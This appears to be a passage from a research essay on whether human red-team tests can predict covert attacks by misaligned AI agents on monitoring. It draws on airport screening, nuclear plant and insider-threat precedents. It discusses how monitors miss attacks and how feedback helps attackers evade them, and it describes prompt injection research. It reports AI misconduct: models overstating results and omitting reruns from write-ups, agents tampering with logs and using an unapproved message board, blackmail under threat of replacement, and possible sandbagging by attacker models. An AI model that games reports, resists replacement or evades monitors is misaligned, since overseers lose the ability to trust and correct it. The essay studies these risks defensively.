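Erasable memory is a more dependable handicap. Hanssen spent years learning how the FBI worked, and an agent that starts every task afresh can't build up that kind of experience. Models also seem to make poor use of the experience they do get. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models improve over repeated attempts at a complex board game, and early results suggested that they struggle to. However, erasing an agent's memory doesn't erase what it learned in training, and many companies want agents to keep notes between tasks because it makes them more useful.

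Models can do little in the physical world. Bazna could photograph papers in the ambassador's house and Wilkinson could carry explosives into a power station, but a program with an email account could have done neither. Redwood Research is most concerned about hardware, because a spy inside an AI company could tamper with it directly, while a model would have to persuade a person to do it.

### Influence over people

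Models can be very persuasive when they argue openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On this evidence, a human tester playing the part of a model and asking a manager for wider access would probably be less convincing than the model itself.

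Hidden persuasion has worked much less well than open persuasion. In a study of 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

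The two findings are compatible. The open conversation had 21 times the effect of the hidden campaign, but a monitor can read an open argument. The hidden campaign is closer to how Philby influenced Britain's understanding of its intelligence, and to what an AI assistant with a concealed aim might try with the analysts it serves. Its small effect suggests that this kind of influence would be harder than people often fear.

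Neither experiment took place in an office, though. People may defend a political opinion more firmly than a judgement about an unfamiliar report, and an agent has to convince a manager only once to get more access. The agent also might not need to hide its argument, since a request for wider access can look like a normal part of the job even to a monitor that reads every word.

### Ingenuity where answers can be checked

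In October 2026 an AI solved 3-SAT, which shows how far a model can go beyond human precedent. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ choices, about a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. Many computer scientists had built other results on this hypothesis.

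Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the hypothesis by presenting a faster method, in which the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation, and a computer checked the proof. OpenAI independently reported a similar result from one of its internal models at about the same time.

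Other results are closer to the work of a hostile insider. Anthropic reports that Claude found programming errors in several major encryption libraries, and then found mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms themselves. Very few employees could do either, and a red team without a cryptography specialist would be unlikely to try. A model can combine this knowledge with competence in law, accounting and office politics, and a red team would need many people to match that combination.

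Redwood Research was worried about abilities that a model hides, and nothing suggests that Claude was hiding its skill at 3-SAT. But if a model can surprise its developer this much without hiding anything, a list of known abilities is a weak basis for deciding which attacks to test.

A model doing mathematics can check a proof or run a program and discard whatever fails. A model trying to deceive a monitor usually gets much less feedback. It may notice when the system blocks an action, but not when the monitor quietly flags the action for someone to read the next day. A model's ingenuity should therefore be less useful for avoiding detection than for proving theorems, unless it has had a chance to learn in training what its overseers miss.

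Models do much worse at AI research itself, where checking an idea takes long and noisy experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method comparable to one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training down, and a fairer comparison lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

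Both models then overstated their results. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which produces an apparent gain even if the method does nothing. For instance, if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out.

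Owen and Bye don't know whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The deception worked only on someone who read just the final write-up, because the records of the models' work revealed it. An experienced human fraudster would not have written down the motive, so a human tester might be harder to catch at this kind of misconduct than these two models were.

The two results involve different models as well as different tasks. The model that solved 3-SAT was an internal one, and both companies have released stronger models than the two that Epoch AI tested. GPT-6 Astra did better on the same task, but mainly because it had apparently memorised the human method, which it used without credit. The newer Fable 5.1 also seemed to have learned the method, but it stopped trying to reproduce it after several failed experiments. Both of these models did moderately well on a wider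 range of office work, scoring 65% on average on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

These weaknesses greatly affect how dangerous current models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The previous edition had rated it "very low", as the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The report's first supporting claim for the low rating was that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

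Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

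METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, although METR doubted both Anthropic's monitoring and its evidence of alignment, it found the models' limited ability a good enough reason to consider the risk low.

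That reason may not last. Misconduct that requires several skills is limited by the weakest of them, and the weakest can improve quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 99% chance of finding a flaw to exploit, a 60% chance of making its work look normal and a 20% chance of keeping its story straight when someone asks questions. If the three are independent, its chance of managing all of them is

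0.99 × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 12%.

A person with chances of 30%, 70% and 80% at the three steps would succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 12% for the model, despite being far worse at finding the flaw. If the next model improves only at answering questions, from 20% to 60%, its overall chance triples to 36%, about twice the person's.

Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Faster development makes this more pressing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year before. The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models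 had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why "human-level" is too simple a comparison

People often ask whether models have reached human level, but the answer would not settle whether human attacks set a bound on a model's. Suppose testers try three strategies against the same monitor, first as themselves and then with a model. All the miss rates here are invented:

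| Strategy | Monitor misses the human | Monitor misses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully planned theft | 40% | 5% |
| Small errors spread over thousands of tasks | 5% | 45% |
| Winning wider access from a manager | 15% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

On average, the human and the model are equally hard to catch, and the human is harder to catch on two of the three strategies. The bound still fails because it compares their hardest cases, and the model's (45%) is harder to catch than the human's (40%). A company that tested only with people would conclude that spreading small errors was the easiest of the three strategies to catch, and might reasonably spend its money on preventing theft.

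A single weakness can also hide a model's strengths. A model could know more than any employee and work a hundred times as fast, yet be easier to catch whatever it tries, because the monitor can read its plans. METR's exercise at Anthropic suggests this was roughly the situation in the first half of 2026. If the monitor could no longer read those plans, its miss rate could rise for many strategies at once, even if the model were no more intelligent.

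Human testers can imitate some of a model's circumstances, for example by letting the monitor read their notes and giving up help from friends outside the company. But it's much harder for a few people to imitate sixty copies of a model working through the night, or to use an ability that no person has, so testers need attacks carried out by models to cover those advantages.

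## How well test attacks devised by people predict real ones

People who test AI monitoring imitate an attacker very unlike themselves. Their results can still be a fair guide to how often the monitor misses attacks, if whoever runs the test corrects for the differences. Airports, nuclear plants and computer security programs have used pretend attackers for years, and their experience shows what happens when testers don't make these corrections.

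### What a tester needs to stand in for a stronger attacker

| What the tester needs | How a test can fall short | Usual effect on the measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge of the monitoring | Testers have to guess how the monitor works | Too low |
| Enough time and tries | Testers have a day, and the model has had thousands of attempts | Too low |
| The model's access | Testers work in a cut-down copy of the system | Too low |
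| A real incentive to win | Testers earn the same whatever happens | Too low |
| Credit for steps that a model could take and a person could not | Testers give up on an attack that is beyond any human | Too low |

All five failures make the monitor look better than it is. A test can also make it look worse than it is if the testers have an advantage the model lacks. The METR researcher at Anthropic, for example, could plan out of the monitors' sight.

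Testers usually need to be told how the monitor works if they are to know what the model knows, because a model may have read a description of the monitor or helped write its code. Computer security has a standard rule, dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that defenders should assume the attacker knows the design of the defence. Testers who don't know the design make more attempts that the monitor easily catches, which lowers the measured miss rate.

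The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose each new idea has a 0.5% chance of getting past the monitor, and the attacker can see which ideas work. A tester with time for 20 ideas has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of finding one that works. With 650 ideas, as many as Claude tried in its first session on the Riemann hypothesis, the chance is about 96%. This advantage depends on feedback, since an attacker who can't tell which attempts the monitor flagged doesn't know which idea to keep. Testers should therefore get about as much feedback as the model might have had in training, although a company may not know how much that was.

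In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the incentives for people included fixed payments, prize money and appeals to help make AI safe. People on a fixed payment have little financial reason to keep looking after the obvious ideas have failed.

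Feffer and colleagues also argue that the instructions testers receive limit which harms an exercise can find. They had one AI model attack five others under 45 sets of instructions, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined it. Human testers might respond differently, but a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers were asked to do.

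The hardest condition to meet is giving human testers credit for steps that a model could do much better. Suppose an attack begins with reading 40,000 files overnight to find one weakness, and a human tester has a 10% chance of finding it in time. Suppose also that the monitor misses the rest of the attack half the time. The tester then succeeds in 5% of trials, while a model that always found the weakness would succeed in 50%. Having a model do the reading and a person do the rest would be better than having a referee tell the tester where the weakness is. With the referee's help, the log wouldn't contain the 40,000 file reads, which might have alerted the monitor, so the tester's success rate could be too high.

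### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers in the United States, and undercover testers regularly try to carry fake bombs and weapons past its staff. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. That is a miss rate of about 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 99% if the tests were independent. In one test, a screener patted down the tester after an alarm went off but didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back.

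One possible defence was that the testers were unrealistically good. Two years earlier the head of the TSA, John Pistole, had called its testers "super terrorists" who could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do". Fortune (2015) set out the same argument about the new results, saying that the testers, unlike terrorists, knew where screeners were less likely to look. If that were right, 96% would overstate how often real attackers would succeed.

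The inspector general, John Roth, rejected this. He told senators that the testers were auditors from his own office without "any specialized background or training in this kind of work" (Washington Times, 2015). A determined terrorist group could probably prepare better, which would make 96% closer to a minimum. But the auditors may have known more than an ordinary passenger, because their office had carried out eight covert audits of airport screening since 2004 (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*).

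Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified that the auditors had tested the whole checkpoint at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them. They found failures of equipment, procedure and human judgement. The results were not a surprise, because the agency's own covert tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Because two separate teams got similar results, it is less likely that either result came from some peculiarity of the testers.

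The same workforce had done much better on other tests. Pistole's successor, Peter Neffenger, pointed out that screeners had repeatedly shown their knowledge in annual proficiency evaluations, as Government Executive (2015) reported. But because officers know they are being tested in these evaluations, the results can show that they know how to search a bag but are weak evidence of how carefully they search the thousandth bag on an ordinary day.

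Even covert tests can become known to the people being tested. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how a contractor repeated the covert tests that TSA staff had been running at their local airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the choice of attack can't explain the difference because the attacks were the same. The agency concluded that the local tests had probably made screening look better than it was, partly because local staff had trouble keeping them secret.

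The TSA then told airports to vary the times of the tests and stop recruiting testers from the airport they were testing. It also sent teams from elsewhere to repeat some of the local tests. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018 and found that the local and outside teams' results were consistently close enough for checked baggage, but not for checkpoints. That makes sense if screeners still recognised testers, because they meet passengers at a checkpoint but see only the luggage in a baggage room.

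GAO also criticised the choice of attacks. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios that used the lanes where trusted passengers get lighter screening. Of the 30 scenarios that one TSA office chose for its tests the next year, only one used such a lane. The office chose them mainly by its staff's judgement of which procedures screeners often got wrong. That is a reasonable way to find bad habits, but an average over those 30 scenarios would be a poor estimate of the risk from the attacks the TSA expected.

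Real attacks provide almost no way to check any of these figures. Roth lists several attackers, including Richard Reid, who boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes, and the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Both boarded in Europe, so neither had to get a bomb through an American checkpoint. According to Fortune, critics of the agency said the years without an attack showed only that no attack had succeeded. If nobody tries to bring a bomb through, a checkpoint that would miss 96% of bombs has the same record as one that would miss 1%.

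The tests were still useful for finding faults, but did not ensure that anyone fixed them. One TSA office had submitted nine weaknesses since 2015 to a new agency-wide process, which had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018.

### The attacker a nuclear plant has to withstand

Security at American nuclear power plants is based on a written description of the kind of attack that guards must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, calls this the "design basis threat". The description covers the attackers' weapons and training and the possibility of help from an insider, though the most specific details are secret. In regular exercises, mock attackers with these capabilities try to reach equipment that a real attacker could destroy to release radiation.

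A written description lets everyone who is allowed to read it know what a good result means, but somebody has to decide what to include. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the commission made the described attack more severe, with more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb. Congress's auditors reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the commission's specialists had based their first recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do. The specialists then changed some of those recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which objected to the inclusion of certain weapons, among other things.

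Commission officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The auditors thought the process still made it look as if the changes were based on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. Some outside critics wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The commission maintained that it could expect only so much of a private guard force, and that the government had to deal with anything beyond that.

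The commission's position may be sensible as policy, since no power company can maintain an army. But if cost helps determine how the attacker is described, a plant can pass the test without being able to stop attackers that are too expensive to defend against. An AI company has a similar incentive to limit its red team, because each extra ability it gives the testers may reveal a problem it has to fix before it can use a model.

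The exercises have had other weaknesses. In 2003 Congress's auditors reported that plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the mock attackers had not trained to operate like terrorists. The next year the industry chose the security company Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers, although Wackenhut already supplied the guards at about half the plants. A victory for the attackers could therefore embarrass their own employer. This probably weakened their incentive to win, though it doesn't prove they held back. The 2006 report described an exercise in which a lapse in secrecy about the planned attack may have helped the guards, much as at the airports.

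No armed team has ever assaulted an American nuclear power plant, so nobody knows how well the exercises predict the outcome of a real assault. The bombing at Koeberg and the apparent sabotage at San Onofre involved insiders, and an exercise built around an armed assault does little to test whether plant staff would notice an employee quietly damaging a generator.

### Invented insiders in real computer records

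The closest precedent for testing the monitoring of AI agents is ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator et al., 2013) describes one of its projects. The researchers had records of computer activity by about 5,500 employees of a large company, some 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team inserted invented malicious activity modelled on real insiders, and the researchers tested whether their software could find it.

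The software used over 100 measures of activity to rank "user-days", meaning one person's activity on one day, by how suspicious they looked. Its best score was 0.979, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Among 5,500 employees, a score of 0.979 means that about 115 innocent people (2.1%) would look more suspicious than the insider on a typical day.

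Senator and colleagues also reported that malicious user-days were up to 65 times as common among the 50 most suspicious as in the whole dataset. The usefulness of that improvement depends on how rare insiders are. If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious, about 6.5% of the top 50, or three of them, would be malicious. If one in 100,000 were, an investigator would have to read about 30 lists of 50 to find one malicious user-day.

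ADAMS met some of the conditions better than the airports or the nuclear plants did. The red team worked separately from the people who built the software, and the background activity came from real office workers. A later paper from the project, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014), used eight months of data and scenarios that the developers knew nothing about beforehand. A combination of many detectors came within 5% of the best individual detector, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. This is an encouraging result for detecting unfamiliar attacks, although people had still devised all the scenarios.

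However, an invented insider in an old log can't react to the monitoring the way Hanssen did when he checked the FBI's files for his own name, or the way a scheming model might. The scenarios were also based on known cases, so they probably underrepresented careful insiders who have never been caught. Both problems tend to make the measured miss rate too low.

Senator and colleagues scored the software on how well it found the insiders the red team had invented. If one of the 5,500 employees really was stealing secrets, finding that person would have counted as a false alarm. Neither paper compares success on invented insiders with success on real ones, so ADAMS, like the airport tests and the nuclear exercises, doesn't show how well invented attacks predict real ones.

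### People and machines as testers of AI models

Researchers who test AI models can directly compare human attackers with automated ones. Much of this work is on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

In October 2025, people still seemed to have the advantage. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues put considerable resources into designing attacks for each defence, and more than 90% of these succeeded against most of the defences. Against two defences, a fixed collection of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated attack that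 adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants, who defeated the defences in every scenario. The researchers wrote that human testers "remain the most effective source" of attacks tailored to a defence, but noted that people are expensive and vary in skill. OpenAI had earlier reported that automated testers produced many attacks, but often repeated known strategies or found new ones that didn't work.

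By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an AI model specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a set of prompt injection scenarios from an earlier contest, the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It learned by playing against models that were learning to resist it, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

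Part of the advantage came from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did roughly as well as people when it could not try out its attacks, and considerably better when it could test them on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, so specialised training also helped. On ten other tasks that involved stealing simulated data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but got stuck on the hard ones.

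Wallace and colleagues say the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every setting, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. People could not use this strength in the contest because the organizers had chosen the scenarios in advance. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside automated ones.

The same work shows how misleading old human attacks can become. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks by GPT-Red, then reran the human attacks from the contest, and none worked. On several sets of harder attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Anyone who tested it with only the human attacks would have thought the problem was solved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human attackers, because some of the harder sets contained only attacks that had already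 worked well, and the human attacks dated from before GPT-5.6 existed. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the contest's own scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

### Attacks on a model and covert acts by a model

None of these figures measures how often monitoring misses an attack. In a prompt injection test, the attacker is an outsider and the model is the victim. The attacker wins if the model obeys, which a program can usually check within minutes, and loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. A misaligned model working as an agent already has access, but it must do its assigned work well enough to keep it, and must make a long record of actions look normal.

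GPT-Red's lead over people could be much smaller in covert sabotage, or might not exist, because its great strength is learning from repeated attempts with clear results, which an agent trying to hide from a monitor seldom gets. But a developer could give an automated tester the same kind of feedback by building a practice environment for covert attacks. The tester might then become much harder to catch than the model it was imitating, and the test would overestimate how often the monitor misses that model's attacks.

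If the AI model playing the attacker in a test is misaligned, it may have a reason to do badly, because a weak attack would leave the monitor's flaws unfixed, so they could be exploited later. A company could reduce this risk by using several unrelated models and keeping some human testers, who don't have that incentive.

Skilled people can find weaknesses in monitoring. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several in three weeks of testing with deep access to OpenAI's systems. Their findings don't establish whether a model would find and use the same weaknesses, and the best evidence on that comes from real incidents.

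So far, the models in known incidents have been easier to catch than a good human tester. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that they have been relatively bad at hiding what they did, leaving plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in the logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours. Even fast detection can leave time for harm if nobody stops the agent.

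A model that conceals its conduct poorly may still have tried to hide it. In the Hugging Face incident, where Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents using an unapproved message board, some agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Running existing safeguards on the record of a real incident is a more direct check than the airports, the nuclear plants or ADAMS could offer, because the conduct is real and a model produced it.

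There are still too few such incidents to confirm a low miss rate. If a monitor caught all ten incidents in a company's records, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the exact formula for clean tests. The sample would also include only incidents that somebody had already noticed, just as Herbig's database includes only known spies.

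## Which lessons about detecting human insiders carry over to models

Governments and companies have spent decades learning to catch disloyal employees, and reusing their methods could save a lot of work if those methods also caught misaligned models. Martin and Mercer divide the methods into pre-trust measures, such as background checks, which come before an organization gives someone access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, which come afterwards. Both depend on what they call foundations, such as governance and workplace culture.

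Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many of these methods have only limited scientific evidence behind them, even for people. In *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation with Shlegeris, retired FBI agent Steve Kelly doubts that anybody knows whether the US government is better or worse at detecting insiders than other countries (Kelly, 2025). For each method, it matters how well it has worked on people and whether models share whatever makes it work.

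### Vetting and signs of motive

Vetting is meant to predict betrayal from a person's history and circumstances. For an American security clearance, investigators sometimes look back to when the applicant was 18 and interview neighbours. They look for crimes, large debts and ties to hostile groups. They repeat the check later, because a loyal employee may run into money trouble or come to resent the employer.

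The FBI's initial check on Hanssen gave no sign that he was likely to spy. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the bureau checked him again only once in 25 years, in 1996. The investigators mainly interviewed references he had supplied, didn't interview Hanssen himself, and left several warning signs unresolved. Hanssen later said that having to disclose his finances in detail would have deterred him more than any other security measure. Such disclosure would probably have done little to stop Montes, who wasn't spying for money.

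Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent in models for debts, suspicious travel or criminal friends. The nearest substitutes they find are a model's training data and the values its developer tried to instil afterwards. They also suggest treating a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results, as a kind of CV, and say that a body such as AISI could keep something like criminal records for models. Both would be useful, but a developer usually writes its own model card, and a record of past misconduct covers only what somebody noticed.

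Instructions may be the best visible sign of a current model's motives. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. A company can't read an employee's private grievances, but it can check an agent's whole assignment for such conflicts before work starts. This check can miss a harmful goal that the model acquired in training, because such a goal may not appear in its instructions.

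Graves wants agencies to recheck models periodically, as they do cleared officers, and to take account of changes in training and newly discovered kinds of failure. Pistillo and colleagues add that agencies should define in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access. The US government has to investigate each of the about four million people with clearances, but one thorough check of a model covers every identical copy, and any mistake in that check applies to all of them.

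Another approach is to assume a motive instead of looking for one. British government guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as all necessary for an insider to do harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, compared this guidance with a safety plan they had written for a fictional robotics company that uses a coding agent. Their plan covers capability and opportunity but gives little attention to motivation, because it assumes that the agent is misaligned. This makes sense when nobody can measure motivation reliably, but a company may pay for precautions against a model that would never have done anything wrong.

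### Lie detectors and readings of internal activity

A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily responses such as breathing and blood flow while an examiner asks questions. American agencies use it both to investigate particular crimes and to screen employees nobody suspects. A committee of scientists reviewed the screening at the US government's request and concluded that the results were too inaccurate to rely on, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). An innocent person may react out of anxiety, and a trained spy can learn to imitate the responses of someone telling the truth. Screening questions also have to be generic, because there is no known offence to ask about.

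Even a better test would work poorly because spies are so rare. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, including 20 serious security violators, take a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If the test is sensitive enough to catch 16 of the 20, it also flags about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 1% of those who fail are guilty. An agency can make the test less sensitive to flag fewer innocent people, but then most of the violators pass.

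The same test is far more useful once there is a suspect. In another of the committee's examples, the test catches half of the guilty. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being guilty if investigators already put the chance at 50%, but only a 0.4% chance if one person in 1,000 is guilty.

Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 despite signs that he was lying about money, according to Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*. In the first test, he reacted when asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried that one might approach him at his next posting, and the examiner accepted this explanation. Language models are also good at producing plausible explanations, so a company that asks a model about a suspicious action should check its answer against the logs.

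The committee thought much of the polygraph's usefulness came from its mystique, since some people confess because they believe the machine will expose them. This is unlikely to work on a model whose training data includes the committee's findings.

A polygraph won't work on a model, which has no pulse to measure, but a company can question the model thousands of times in different words and erase its memory after each attempt. Inconsistent answers could reveal something a single interview would miss, though the model might give the same false denial every time. A confession isn't conclusive either, because the model may be role-playing a guilty employee.

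Researchers can also partly read what happens inside a model, which no investigator can do with a person. Graves describes an Anthropic method, natural language autoencoders, that translates some of the numerical patterns inside Claude into ordinary sentences. The translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test more often than they said so. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation showed it considering how to avoid detection, which its written output alone might not have revealed.

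These readings are better evidence than a polygraph chart because they can show what a model is considering, while the chart shows only that a person is agitated. But the translations are partial and can be wrong. If a company used them to screen millions of ordinary tasks, even a small error rate would produce many false accusations. For the same reason, they should, like polygraphs, be more useful for investigating an action that already looks suspicious. Using them for training is also risky, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking readings might learn to produce them without becoming more honest.

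### Activity logs and false alarms

After Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks, the US government required its agencies to set up insider threat programs. Kelly describes these as small teams that assume an insider is already present and search the agency's records for unusual behaviour. He recommends keeping such a team somewhat independent of the security department, which might otherwise have to investigate its own failures.

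Logs can expose an insider whatever the motive, and they would probably have exposed Hanssen. They should work at least as well on AI agents, which do nearly everything through a computer. Martin and Mercer think companies could adapt existing software for detecting unusual user behaviour and software for detecting sensitive data leaving the organization.

Deciding what counts as unusual is harder with models. Software for catching human insiders often compares an employee with colleagues in similar jobs. If every copy of a model has the same bad habit, no copy stands out. The company would need to compare the copies with a different model, such as an older version or another developer's model, doing the same tasks.

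Rare offences cause the same trouble for monitors as for polygraphs. In the earlier example, a company's agents took a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of the million are harmful and that the monitor flags 90% of those:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them flag actual harmful actions. That is about as bad as the committee's polygraph example. This monitor's false-alarm rate is 160 times lower, but harmful actions are also 200 times rarer than violators were in that example. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take 21 people a full working day.

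A second check can greatly reduce the number of alerts staff have to read. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and throws out 99% of the false ones, only about 18 alerts remain, 8 of them real, but the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check has the same weaknesses as the first, many of the false alerts will pass both.

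Staff could also read a random sample of the original alerts. If they read 300 of the 1,009, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the nine real ones. If copies of one model took all nine actions, a single confirmed case would give the company reason to investigate every copy. This works only if the person reading the alert recognises the harm, which may be difficult if the agent has left a flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

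### Separation of duties

Many organizations divide sensitive work so that no employee can do serious harm alone. In *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, Shlegeris describes two such rules at technology companies: several engineers must approve a dangerous command before anyone runs it, and a colleague must review new code before it can reach sensitive data. Both rules work because the reviewers are probably honest. One reader of the post pointed out that different people also have different interests, so an accountant and an electrician would find it much harder to agree on a scheme to cheat their client than if they shared a brain.

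This protection is weaker when a copy of the model reviews the model's work, because both may be scheming. Even two honest copies may overlook the same things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of hidden flaws. Only 4% of the flaws get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if they always miss the same ones. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both.

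Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check one another. This should make the models less likely to share a hostile goal. It may help less with shared blind spots, since different developers train their models on much of the same text.

Barrett and colleagues go further in their plan for the robotics company. Two people review any change that affects safety, and the reviewing engineer can't be the one who gave the agent the task. Reviewers first look at the change without the agent's explanation, so that a persuasive account doesn't influence them. A checking tool that the agent helped build doesn't count as an independent check. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that independent reviewers can still overlook a well-hidden flaw, and they haven't yet gathered evidence of how well these measures work.

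Organizations also limit the damage any insider can do by giving each person only the access their job requires. This carries over easily to AI agents, because a computer can enforce the same limits on an agent as on an employee. These limits often get in the way of work, and Kelly said that most minor security violations come from people trying to get the job done. Shlegeris replied that if employees constantly push against the limits, it becomes harder to notice the one who does so maliciously. Overeager agents create the same problem, so training them to respect ordinary limits would make the remaining violations more informative.

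### Informants and worried colleagues

Informants have exposed spies whom routine checks missed. Graves notes, for example, that the FBI identified Hanssen with evidence from a Russian source. A model acting alone, like a lone saboteur, has no customer whose staff might inform on it. An informant could still help if a foreign government had tampered with the model, but if the model acquired a bad goal by accident in training, companies lose one of the best ways to find insiders their own monitoring misses.

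Colleagues are another source of tips. When Hanssen's brother-in-law reported his suspicions, the supervisor who heard them had no procedure for passing them on, and the FBI had no central office to collect them. OpenAI had a similar problem with the early warning about its agents' shared notes. This lesson carries over to models unchanged because the failure is in the organization.

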